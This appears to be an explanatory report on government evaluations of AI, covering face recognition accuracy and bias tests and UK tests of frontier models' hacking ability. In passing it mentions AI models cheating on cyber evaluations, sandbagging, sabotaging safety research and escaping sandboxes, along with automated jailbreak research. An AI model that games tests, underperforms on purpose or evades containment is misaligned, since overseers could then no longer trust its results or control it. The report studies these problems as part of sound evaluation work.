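# Government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems: what they establish and what they do not

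## Who tests AI for governments and what kinds of test they run

A government-sponsored evaluation of an AI system is a planned test that a public body runs or pays for and that produces a recorded result. Some of this work is narrow and long-running. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, has measured the error rates of face recognition software since the early 2000s. Much of the rest dates from 2023 or later and concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments want to know whether such a model could help somebody break into a hospital's computers or make a chemical weapon, and whether a determined user can get past its refusals. They also want to know whether it saves civil servants time.

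### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) linked the new name to a turn towards defence and national security. UK AISI was part of the science department until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department. Responsibility for it then moved to the Cabinet Office under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute does research, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It employs more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release, and according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it shares the findings with developers, national security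 partners and other governments.

UK AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noting that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before their public release. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 12 October, however, the institute was working on the latest generation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers have since proposed a legal power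 to inspect AI companies and test their products, which Smith described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

The American counterpart is part of NIST. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published evaluations. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which fits a September 2026 presidential order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

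NIST sets out CAISI's remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The remit covers unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also covers comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries, including a search for backdoors, meaning hidden ways to make a system misbehave. The centre is also industry's main point of contact for testing, and it represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. In March, NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of American AI among the centre's focus areas. The centre can still measure accurately while promoting American interests, but readers of its reports on Chinese models should know that it has both roles.

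CAISI's remit doesn't let it compel developers either, and it gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. They allow testing before and after public release. Open-weight models need no agreement because anyone can download, run and alter them, so CAISI could evaluate the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without asking their makers. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has a separate AI programme.

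The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, according to the AI Security Institute: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a 2025 meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The members try to agree on how to test AI systems. They have published a list of shared practices and open questions for automated evaluations, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Network is a forum, so access to models comes through whichever member has it. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and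 request access to them.

Audit offices also review governments' use of AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and examines how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. Its auditors seldom test models themselves. They look at whether an agency that bought a face recognition system, for example, ever measured its accuracy, and whether anyone checks that it still works. In 2021 GAO published a framework for such audits, which groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Federal law entitles GAO to agencies' records, which is more than UK AISI can demand from a developer. But GAO has no general right to access a private company's model, and agencies may decline its recommendations.

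### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Like a school spelling test, it gives everyone the same questions and marks them the same way, so the scores are comparable. A program might put several hundred questions to an AI model and score the answers automatically. In 2024, the AI Security Institute called this a common technique for quick assessment, and it remains the cheapest way to compare many models.

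A capability test measures the most a model can do when it has help. Testers call this help "elicitation", and it consists of the prompts, tools and computing budget they give the model. Part of that budget is the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. Tests of hacking ability often take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can practise an attack from start to finish without harming anyone.

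A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the behaviour. Psychologists have tested people in a similar way by leaving wallets in the street, where any finder could keep them, and counting how many come back. UK AISI has run equivalent tests on AI models, for example by giving them safety research to do and watching for sabotage. A capability result cannot replace a behaviour result, or vice versa, because a model may be able to sabotage the work and never do it, or may try and be bad at it.

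Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Some are built into the model, and others are added around it as filters. Testers try to get past them, usually by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. They can write the attacks by hand or automate them. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's defences across many different requests. With open-weight models, testers also have to consider that an attacker could retrain the model until it stops refusing.

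Unlike these tests, which need no human user, a study with people measures what they achieve or believe after using an AI system. A cookery teacher could toss a coin for each pupil, give a recipe app to those who get heads and a printed cookbook to the rest, and compare the cakes. If the app group bakes better, the difference is the uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the system than without it. The teacher assigns the groups by coin toss because the keener cooks might otherwise all pick the app. UK AISI has run large experiments on political persuasion and a pilot study on common workplace tasks. NIST has a draft guide to uplift studies out for public comment until February 2027.

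A field trial tests a system in ordinary use. For example, a bus company might run one electric bus on a normal route through the winter. It will learn things about cold batteries and impatient drivers that a test track would not have shown, but it will find it harder to tell what caused what it sees. The British government's two pilots of frontier models for defending its own computer systems are field trials.

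These labels overlap. A benchmark is a test format that can measure a capability, a behaviour or the strength of a safeguard. UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, for instance, is both a benchmark and a capability test, because it tests whether AI agents can break out of the sealed computing environment they run in.

### From a score to a decision

People run these tests to make decisions. The reasoning from test to decision has four parts: a score on a task, the ability that the score is taken to indicate, the effect that ability is expected to have in real conditions, and the decision based on that effect. Any part can be wrong even when the others are sound.

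In a hypothetical case, a town council wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about housing benefit. Its staff write 200 questions with known answers, and the chatbot gets 184 of them right. Pleased with this score of 92 percent, the council launches the chatbot and closes the telephone line.

The score may mislead. Suppose 80 of the questions came from the council's website, which the model had read in training, and it answered all 80 correctly from memory. On the other 120, it got 104 right, or 87 percent. Models can also cheat, a problem on which the AI Security Institute and NIST have published work.

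The staff wrote their questions in full sentences and included every relevant fact. Even if the 87 percent is accurate, then, it reflects an ability to find the right rule once somebody else has sorted out the facts. The council wanted advice for tenants, and a good part of giving advice is noticing what the person has left out. Statistics can help a little, but they can't show that the questions were of the wrong kind. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model they use to analyse results, which here would include the assumptions they make when generalising beyond the questions they asked.

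The third part fails if the chatbot can give good advice but tenants are no better off. For example, a tenant might type four words and read only the first paragraph of a correct three-paragraph answer. Another might not tell the chatbot about an eviction letter, though she would have mentioned it in passing when phoning the council, and the clerk would have acted on it.

Even if most tenants do get the right answer sooner, that doesn't mean the telephone line should close. Nobody tested the clerks, so the council doesn't know whether they were right 95 percent of the time or 75. The average also doesn't show which tenants are harmed by the mistakes. A month without benefit harms a tenant far more than twenty minutes on hold, and the council could have kept the line open for difficult cases.

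A benchmark can establish an AI system's score cheaply, but it may provide almost no evidence of the system's effect on tenants. A field trial measures that effect directly, but often leaves the cause unclear.

### Why there is usually no pass or fail

Most published government evaluations of AI report how a model performed, usually in comparison with other models or human experts, without giving a pass or fail verdict. This differs from the safety certification of a product such as a kettle, where a laboratory checks the design against a written standard and withholds its mark if the kettle fails.

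The main reason is that nobody has written a standard for frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first being that they don't define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. A tester could set its own limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, but that would be a political choice about risk, and the committee thinks such choices belong to a government that answers to Parliament. The committee also listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt a release. Without that power, a "fail" from UK AISI would oblige nobody to act. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also be reluctant to fail their products, though that is a guess about motives.

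Setting a pass mark is also technically difficult. Unlike a kettle, a frontier model has no fixed list of uses, and its performance depends on the tools and computing budget it is given. UK AISI has shown that raising the cap on computing changes the capability it measures, so the same model could pass on a small budget and fail on a large one. Any pass mark would have to specify the budget, the tools and the version of the model, and would need revising when users found better ways to run it.

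Evaluations inform decisions that others make. Developers use them when deciding how to release a model, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. A buyer can set its own standard for whether a product suits its purposes.

### "The tests did not find it" and "the system cannot do it"

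People most often misread an evaluation when the model fails a task. A single success at breaking into a test network, without cheating, proves that the model can break into that network. A failure shows only that this version of the model failed at these tasks, with these tools and this budget. Someone with more money or a better set-up may succeed next month. The model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its real ability, and UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting that.

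To conclude that a model cannot do something because it did not do it in testing, the tester has to show that the elicitation was about as good as anything a real attacker could manage. The tester also has to show that the tasks were no harder than those in real attacks, since a model could fail harder tasks and still manage the real ones. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, using the case of a system without offensive hacking ability. Better tools can later invalidate the conclusion, even if the model hasn't changed.

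Tests of a model's behaviour can miss behaviours that are rare. Suppose testers run a model 100 times and never see it lie. If its true rate of lying were *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 3 percent. So a clean record over 100 independent runs is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a model that lies 3 times in 100. In general, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. A rate of 3 percent would mean 30,000 lies across a million conversations. The true rate could be higher still, because the calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does everywhere else.

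## Face recognition tests: error rates measured against known answers

Face recognition is easier to test than a chatbot because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the tester can know which. NIST has long run a programme of such tests. Developers from any country can submit their software free of charge, and NIST runs it unaltered on photographs from arrests, visa applications and border crossings. A developer may submit a new version every four months, according to NIST (2016).

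NIST withholds these photographs from developers so they can't train their software on the answers. Some testers of language models keep their benchmarks private for the same reason. NIST (2020) noted one exception, a set of images from the internet, though developers didn't know which images it contained. Participants must let NIST publish their results, which are listed by company and product version. Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's work, stressed that the benchmarks measure performance and do not certify a product.

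### Two errors and one threshold

The software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system's owner picks a threshold, and the system treats any pair of photographs that scores at or above it as the same person. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that fall short of it.

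Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person twice, and a million pairs that each show two different people. With the threshold at 50, the system misses 10 of the same-person pairs (1 percent) and wrongly matches 1,000 of the others (0.1 percent). With the threshold raised to 60, the same software wrongly matches only 10 pairs (0.001 percent) but misses 30 same-person pairs (3 percent). A bank that worries about impostors might choose 60, while a theme park that wants a short queue might choose 50.

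Either error rate therefore means little without the other. In NIST's March 2026 results, for example, an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08 percent of same-person pairs of border photographs at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. That put it 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

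Police usually search for one face in a whole database, which gives the system many more chances to make a false match. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *f* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search through *N* strangers returns at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. In the example, a search through 10,000 strangers would have about a 10 percent chance of a false match at the stricter threshold and would almost certainly produce one at the looser threshold. Some products don't search by making *N* separate comparisons, so NIST also tests searches directly. For these searches, it reports the false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return somebody.

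Some investigators set no threshold and have the system return, say, the 50 closest faces for every search. The false positive rate is then 100 percent by design, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the list.

### The 2019 study of demographic gaps

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how these errors vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. It used the same threshold for everyone within each algorithm, as most real systems do. Most academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any gap in those rates.

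False positives varied much more between groups than false negatives (missed matches). False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, but NIST did not investigate causes. In one-to-one comparisons, women had 2 to 5 times as many false positives as men.

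False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three between demographic groups. Black people had the lowest rate in mugshots, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A buyer who looked only at the mugshot results could therefore misjudge which travellers a border gate would fail to recognise.

People on both sides of the argument about bias cited the study. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* quoted Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in software that guesses a person's sex, as calling the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors who denied the problem. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable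 gap in false positives. Both were right about the data, since most algorithms had gaps and a few, including ones from Idemia and NEC, did not. For this reason Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. They advised owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

Another objection was that tests on good portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". The NIST team replied that false positives were elevated even in high-quality images, and that the border photographs fell short of the usual standards. This reply answers the suggestion that bad photography caused the gaps, but the team did not use surveillance video, so it did not measure how large the gaps are there.

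### NIST's current results

The tests have continued, and the software has improved a great deal. Grother gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 each found a strong match. He now expects a search to succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the database holds a fairly recent photograph of the person, and the search image is unmanipulated and reasonably good. Twins are still a problem, as are children, whose faces change quickly. When NIST searched for people ten years after they were photographed in their early teens, one algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men.

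Demographic gaps also persist. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tables, last updated in March 2025, list each one-to-one algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. NIST compares people only with others in the same group, which is a harder test than pairing people at random because people of the same sex and similar age and origin tend to look more alike.

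A buyer who knows only an algorithm's overall error rate cannot tell how much the rate varies between groups. In figures that Grother presented in June 2026, the false match rate of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics among men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. For database searches, he highlighted false positive rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men, at thresholds meant to give 1 in 500 overall.

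As evidence about software, these tests are about as good as government testing of AI gets. NIST knows the correct answers, and it has enough photographs to measure errors that occur once in a million comparisons. It repeats the tests as new versions arrive, and a police force can look up a product it is considering. Vendors have a commercial reason to take part because they can advertise good results. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its top results in NIST's latest search benchmark. But each result applies to the version that NIST tested, and a customer may be running an older one.

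### The test of Britain's police database

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that British police search the Police National Database with a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain people, and forces make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches start from images such as CCTV stills, doorbell footage and pictures from social media.

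The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's face recognition software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The results appeared in December 2025 as NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL had already studied an NEC system for London's Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023), and it has separately tested Corsight's Apollo 4, a live face recognition system.

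NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, pictures taken on a phone like those police use, ordinary camera shots and selfies. About 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women, made up the rest of the test database. NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not.

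With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives NPL's results with a threshold, in percent. The second column is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the others are false positive rates.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
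| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

In NPL's test, at a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match about 1 time in 10, compared with 1 time in 2,500 for White people. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that NIST's 2019 study also found higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of FBI mugshots. NPL's figure for Black women comes from only 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. The gap between Black women and Black men is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

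Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but created a gap between racial groups in correct matches. The software then found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of the White ones and 87 percent of the Black ones.

A false positive mainly threatens the person in the database who is wrongly matched and may become a suspect. Who that is depends partly on whom the police are looking for. When NPL reweighted its searches to match arrest numbers, with the threshold at 0.7, Black women's share of the top false candidates fell from 37 to 9 percent. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But 9 percent is still far more than Black women's share of those arrests, which was about 1 percent.

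### What police and ministers did next

The Home Office acknowledged in its summary that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It said the software had an over 99 percent chance of finding a person who is in the database at the setting police use, but did not give the threshold. In NPL's results, success rates that high occur at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are wide. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

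The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", as the news site DIGIT reported.

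The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. Police reissued their training and guidance. Ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm from Idemia and planned to test it in early 2026.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement software, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every volunteer it should have and made no false matches, according to the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 7,727, it found 95.3 percent of the Black men and 90.2 percent of the Black women.

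This result is much better than Cognitec's, but the test included only 60 Black women. Even with no false positives among them, the true false positive rate for Black women could be as high as 5 percent (3 divided by 60).

The false positive rate can also depend on the size of the database, and the real one is about a hundred times as large as NPL's. If every comparison carried the same independent risk of a false match, a rate of 0.2 percent in the test would become about 18 percent at that size. Grother and colleagues found that some algorithms keep their rate nearly constant as the database grows, so only a test at full size would establish the actual rate.

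### From a match to an arrest

NPL's photographs were also better than many that police have. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A face filmed by a distant CCTV camera may be only a few dozen pixels wide, and Grother showed that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a photo of a different person. Poor images can therefore produce false matches as well as missed ones. NPL acknowledged that the best threshold may change with image quality, so the safe range it found for Idemia may not hold for doorbell footage.

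Neither agency's error rates cover what an officer does with a match. The Home Office relies on human checks to catch the software's mistakes, but comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. Grother cited research in which the best algorithms did better than most people. The officer's task is even harder because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after false matches.

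The British inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's coverage. Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Users had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

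## UK tests of hacking ability

Testers can score a hacking exercise almost as clearly as NIST scores a comparison of two photographs. They hide a string of characters, the "flag", inside a computer system and tell the model to break in and find it. A model that returns the right string has broken in, unless it cheated. Human hackers train and compete on the same exercise, called capture the flag.

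UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It now uses a suite of 95 short capture-the-flag tasks and a small set of cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack from one end of a network to the other.

### The short tasks

Each task in the suite is a self-contained puzzle with a weakness for the model to find and exploit. Some require reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Others involve attacking a website. UK AISI grades the tasks by difficulty, and the hardest grade is "expert".

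In April 2026 the institute published results for two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent of the expert tasks on average (±8.7 points), and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent (±8.0 points). The 2.8-point gap is far smaller than either margin, so the scores don't establish which model is better at hacking, although Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had done better. The scores are better evidence for UK AISI's own point that, in the words of Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the recent gains "are not limited to a single model family".

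The tasks also show how fast a model can work. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a reverse-engineering task that UK AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

A correct flag doesn't always mean the model solved the puzzle as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a careful tester also reads the record of the model's steps. Even without cheating, solving a short task is much easier than breaking into a company, because someone has already chosen the system to attack and put a usable flaw in it.

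### The first two ranges

The ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which UK AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves industrial controls, the computers that run physical machinery. In both, the model has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover when something doesn't work.

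Long attacks are hard because every step is another chance to fail. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, it would complete the whole attack with probability 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 98 percent per step, that probability would be 52 percent, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase how often a model finishes. In real runs, a model can go back and retry a step, so a failed step doesn't always end the attack. UK AISI also plots the average number of steps each model completes, which shows progress that a count of completed attacks would miss.

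In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model and published its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A buyer or minister who knows only the name "Mythos Preview" can't tell which version a result describes.

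GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones. Reports in April gave it two solves in ten attempts, while the institute's article in May gives three and doesn't explain the change. The difference is not very important, because ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

Take the lower figure. The standard "exact" method finds every true success rate *p* that could plausibly have produced two solves in ten independent attempts. The upper limit is the rate at which two solves or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

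(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.025

This gives a *p* of about 56 percent. The lower limit, about 3 percent, is the rate at which two or more solves would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The table shows the limits for the other results, calculated the same way.

| Model and range | Solves | True success rates that fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, April figure | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
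| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, May figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Even six solves to three is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. If the models were equally good and had nine solves between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

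The solves show that both models can complete the attack, assuming they did not cheat. The intervals account only for chance variation between repeated runs on the same network. Ten runs on The Last Ones test only one network, and another network of similar size could be much easier or harder.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

UK AISI uses its short tasks to measure how quickly models' hacking ability changes. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability.

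Suppose a model solves nearly all the tasks that take an expert 5 minutes, 80 percent of those that take 16 minutes and half of those that take an hour. Its time horizon is then 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability and an hour at 50 percent. UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. The horizon measures how long tasks take an expert, not the model, so a model with a horizon of several hours may need only a few minutes to complete them.

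The institute then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. UK AISI estimated *d* at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate counts from late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

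Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of the suite's tasks of 8 hours or longer on every attempt. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend. UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

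All these figures depend on a cap of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. UK AISI chose this cap to compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the new ones can do. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that recent models would improve further with more. It had already concluded from research with Irregular, a private company that tests AI models' hacking ability, that evaluators need large token budgets.

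The token cap probably affects the estimated rate of improvement as well as the estimated level of ability. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low cap limits their performance more and makes progress look slower. With a larger budget for every model, the estimated doubling time might well have been shorter than 4.7 months. Later work by the institute found that raising the cap does change how fast frontier models seem to improve.

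Removing the cap would create another problem, because the best models would then pass almost every task. An 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent, so the suite can't measure it for a model whose success rate never falls that far. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the cap, and all six every time without it. For these models, UK AISI can give a fairly good lower limit on the time horizon but hardly any upper one.

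The task lengths are another weak point. Human experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and UK AISI relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If every length were too long by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change, because every point on the curve would move by that factor. But the doubling time would be wrong if the lengths of long tasks were off by a larger factor than those of short ones, and the six longest tasks are backed by only a few human timings.

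Still, some checks support the general finding. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's method has some of the same weaknesses, but it uses different tasks. UK AISI's choice of puzzles seems unlikely to explain why the doubling time is a matter of months, though it could affect the exact number.

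### What the early ranges left out

A higher score on these tests implies more danger to real organisations only if real networks resemble the test networks. The first two ranges differed from a well-defended company's network in ways that mostly helped the model. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. The attack also began after the intruder had gained access to the network. Some press coverage missed these differences. Digital Today, for example, described the range as simulating a real network's defences.

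The lack of a penalty for alerts could matter a great deal. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 percent chance that someone would notice the intruder and remove it, a model that never failed a step would reach the end only 19 percent of the time. On the range, an attacker that sets off alerts does as well as one that avoids them. A failed run also uses only computing time. A model with a 20 percent success rate has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but a real company that caught the first attempt would probably make the second one harder.

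The builders also arranged the network's flaws in a chain that led to the goal, so a way through was certain to exist. Real companies make plenty of mistakes too, but those mistakes aren't arranged to form a route for an intruder, and a careful company may have left no usable route.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", to address some of these objections. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. According to the institute's abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build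 the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises the country on computer security, reviewed its design. The work took five months.

UK AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute tested three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest, solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

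Twelve solves in 12 runs fit a true success rate of 74 percent or more, by the same exact method, and 11 in 11 fit a rate of 72 percent or more. So unlike the earlier results, these do show that the models are reliable, at least on this network. They can't show which Astra is more reliable. The two models do differ in speed and price:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
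| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that building a test and passing it are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

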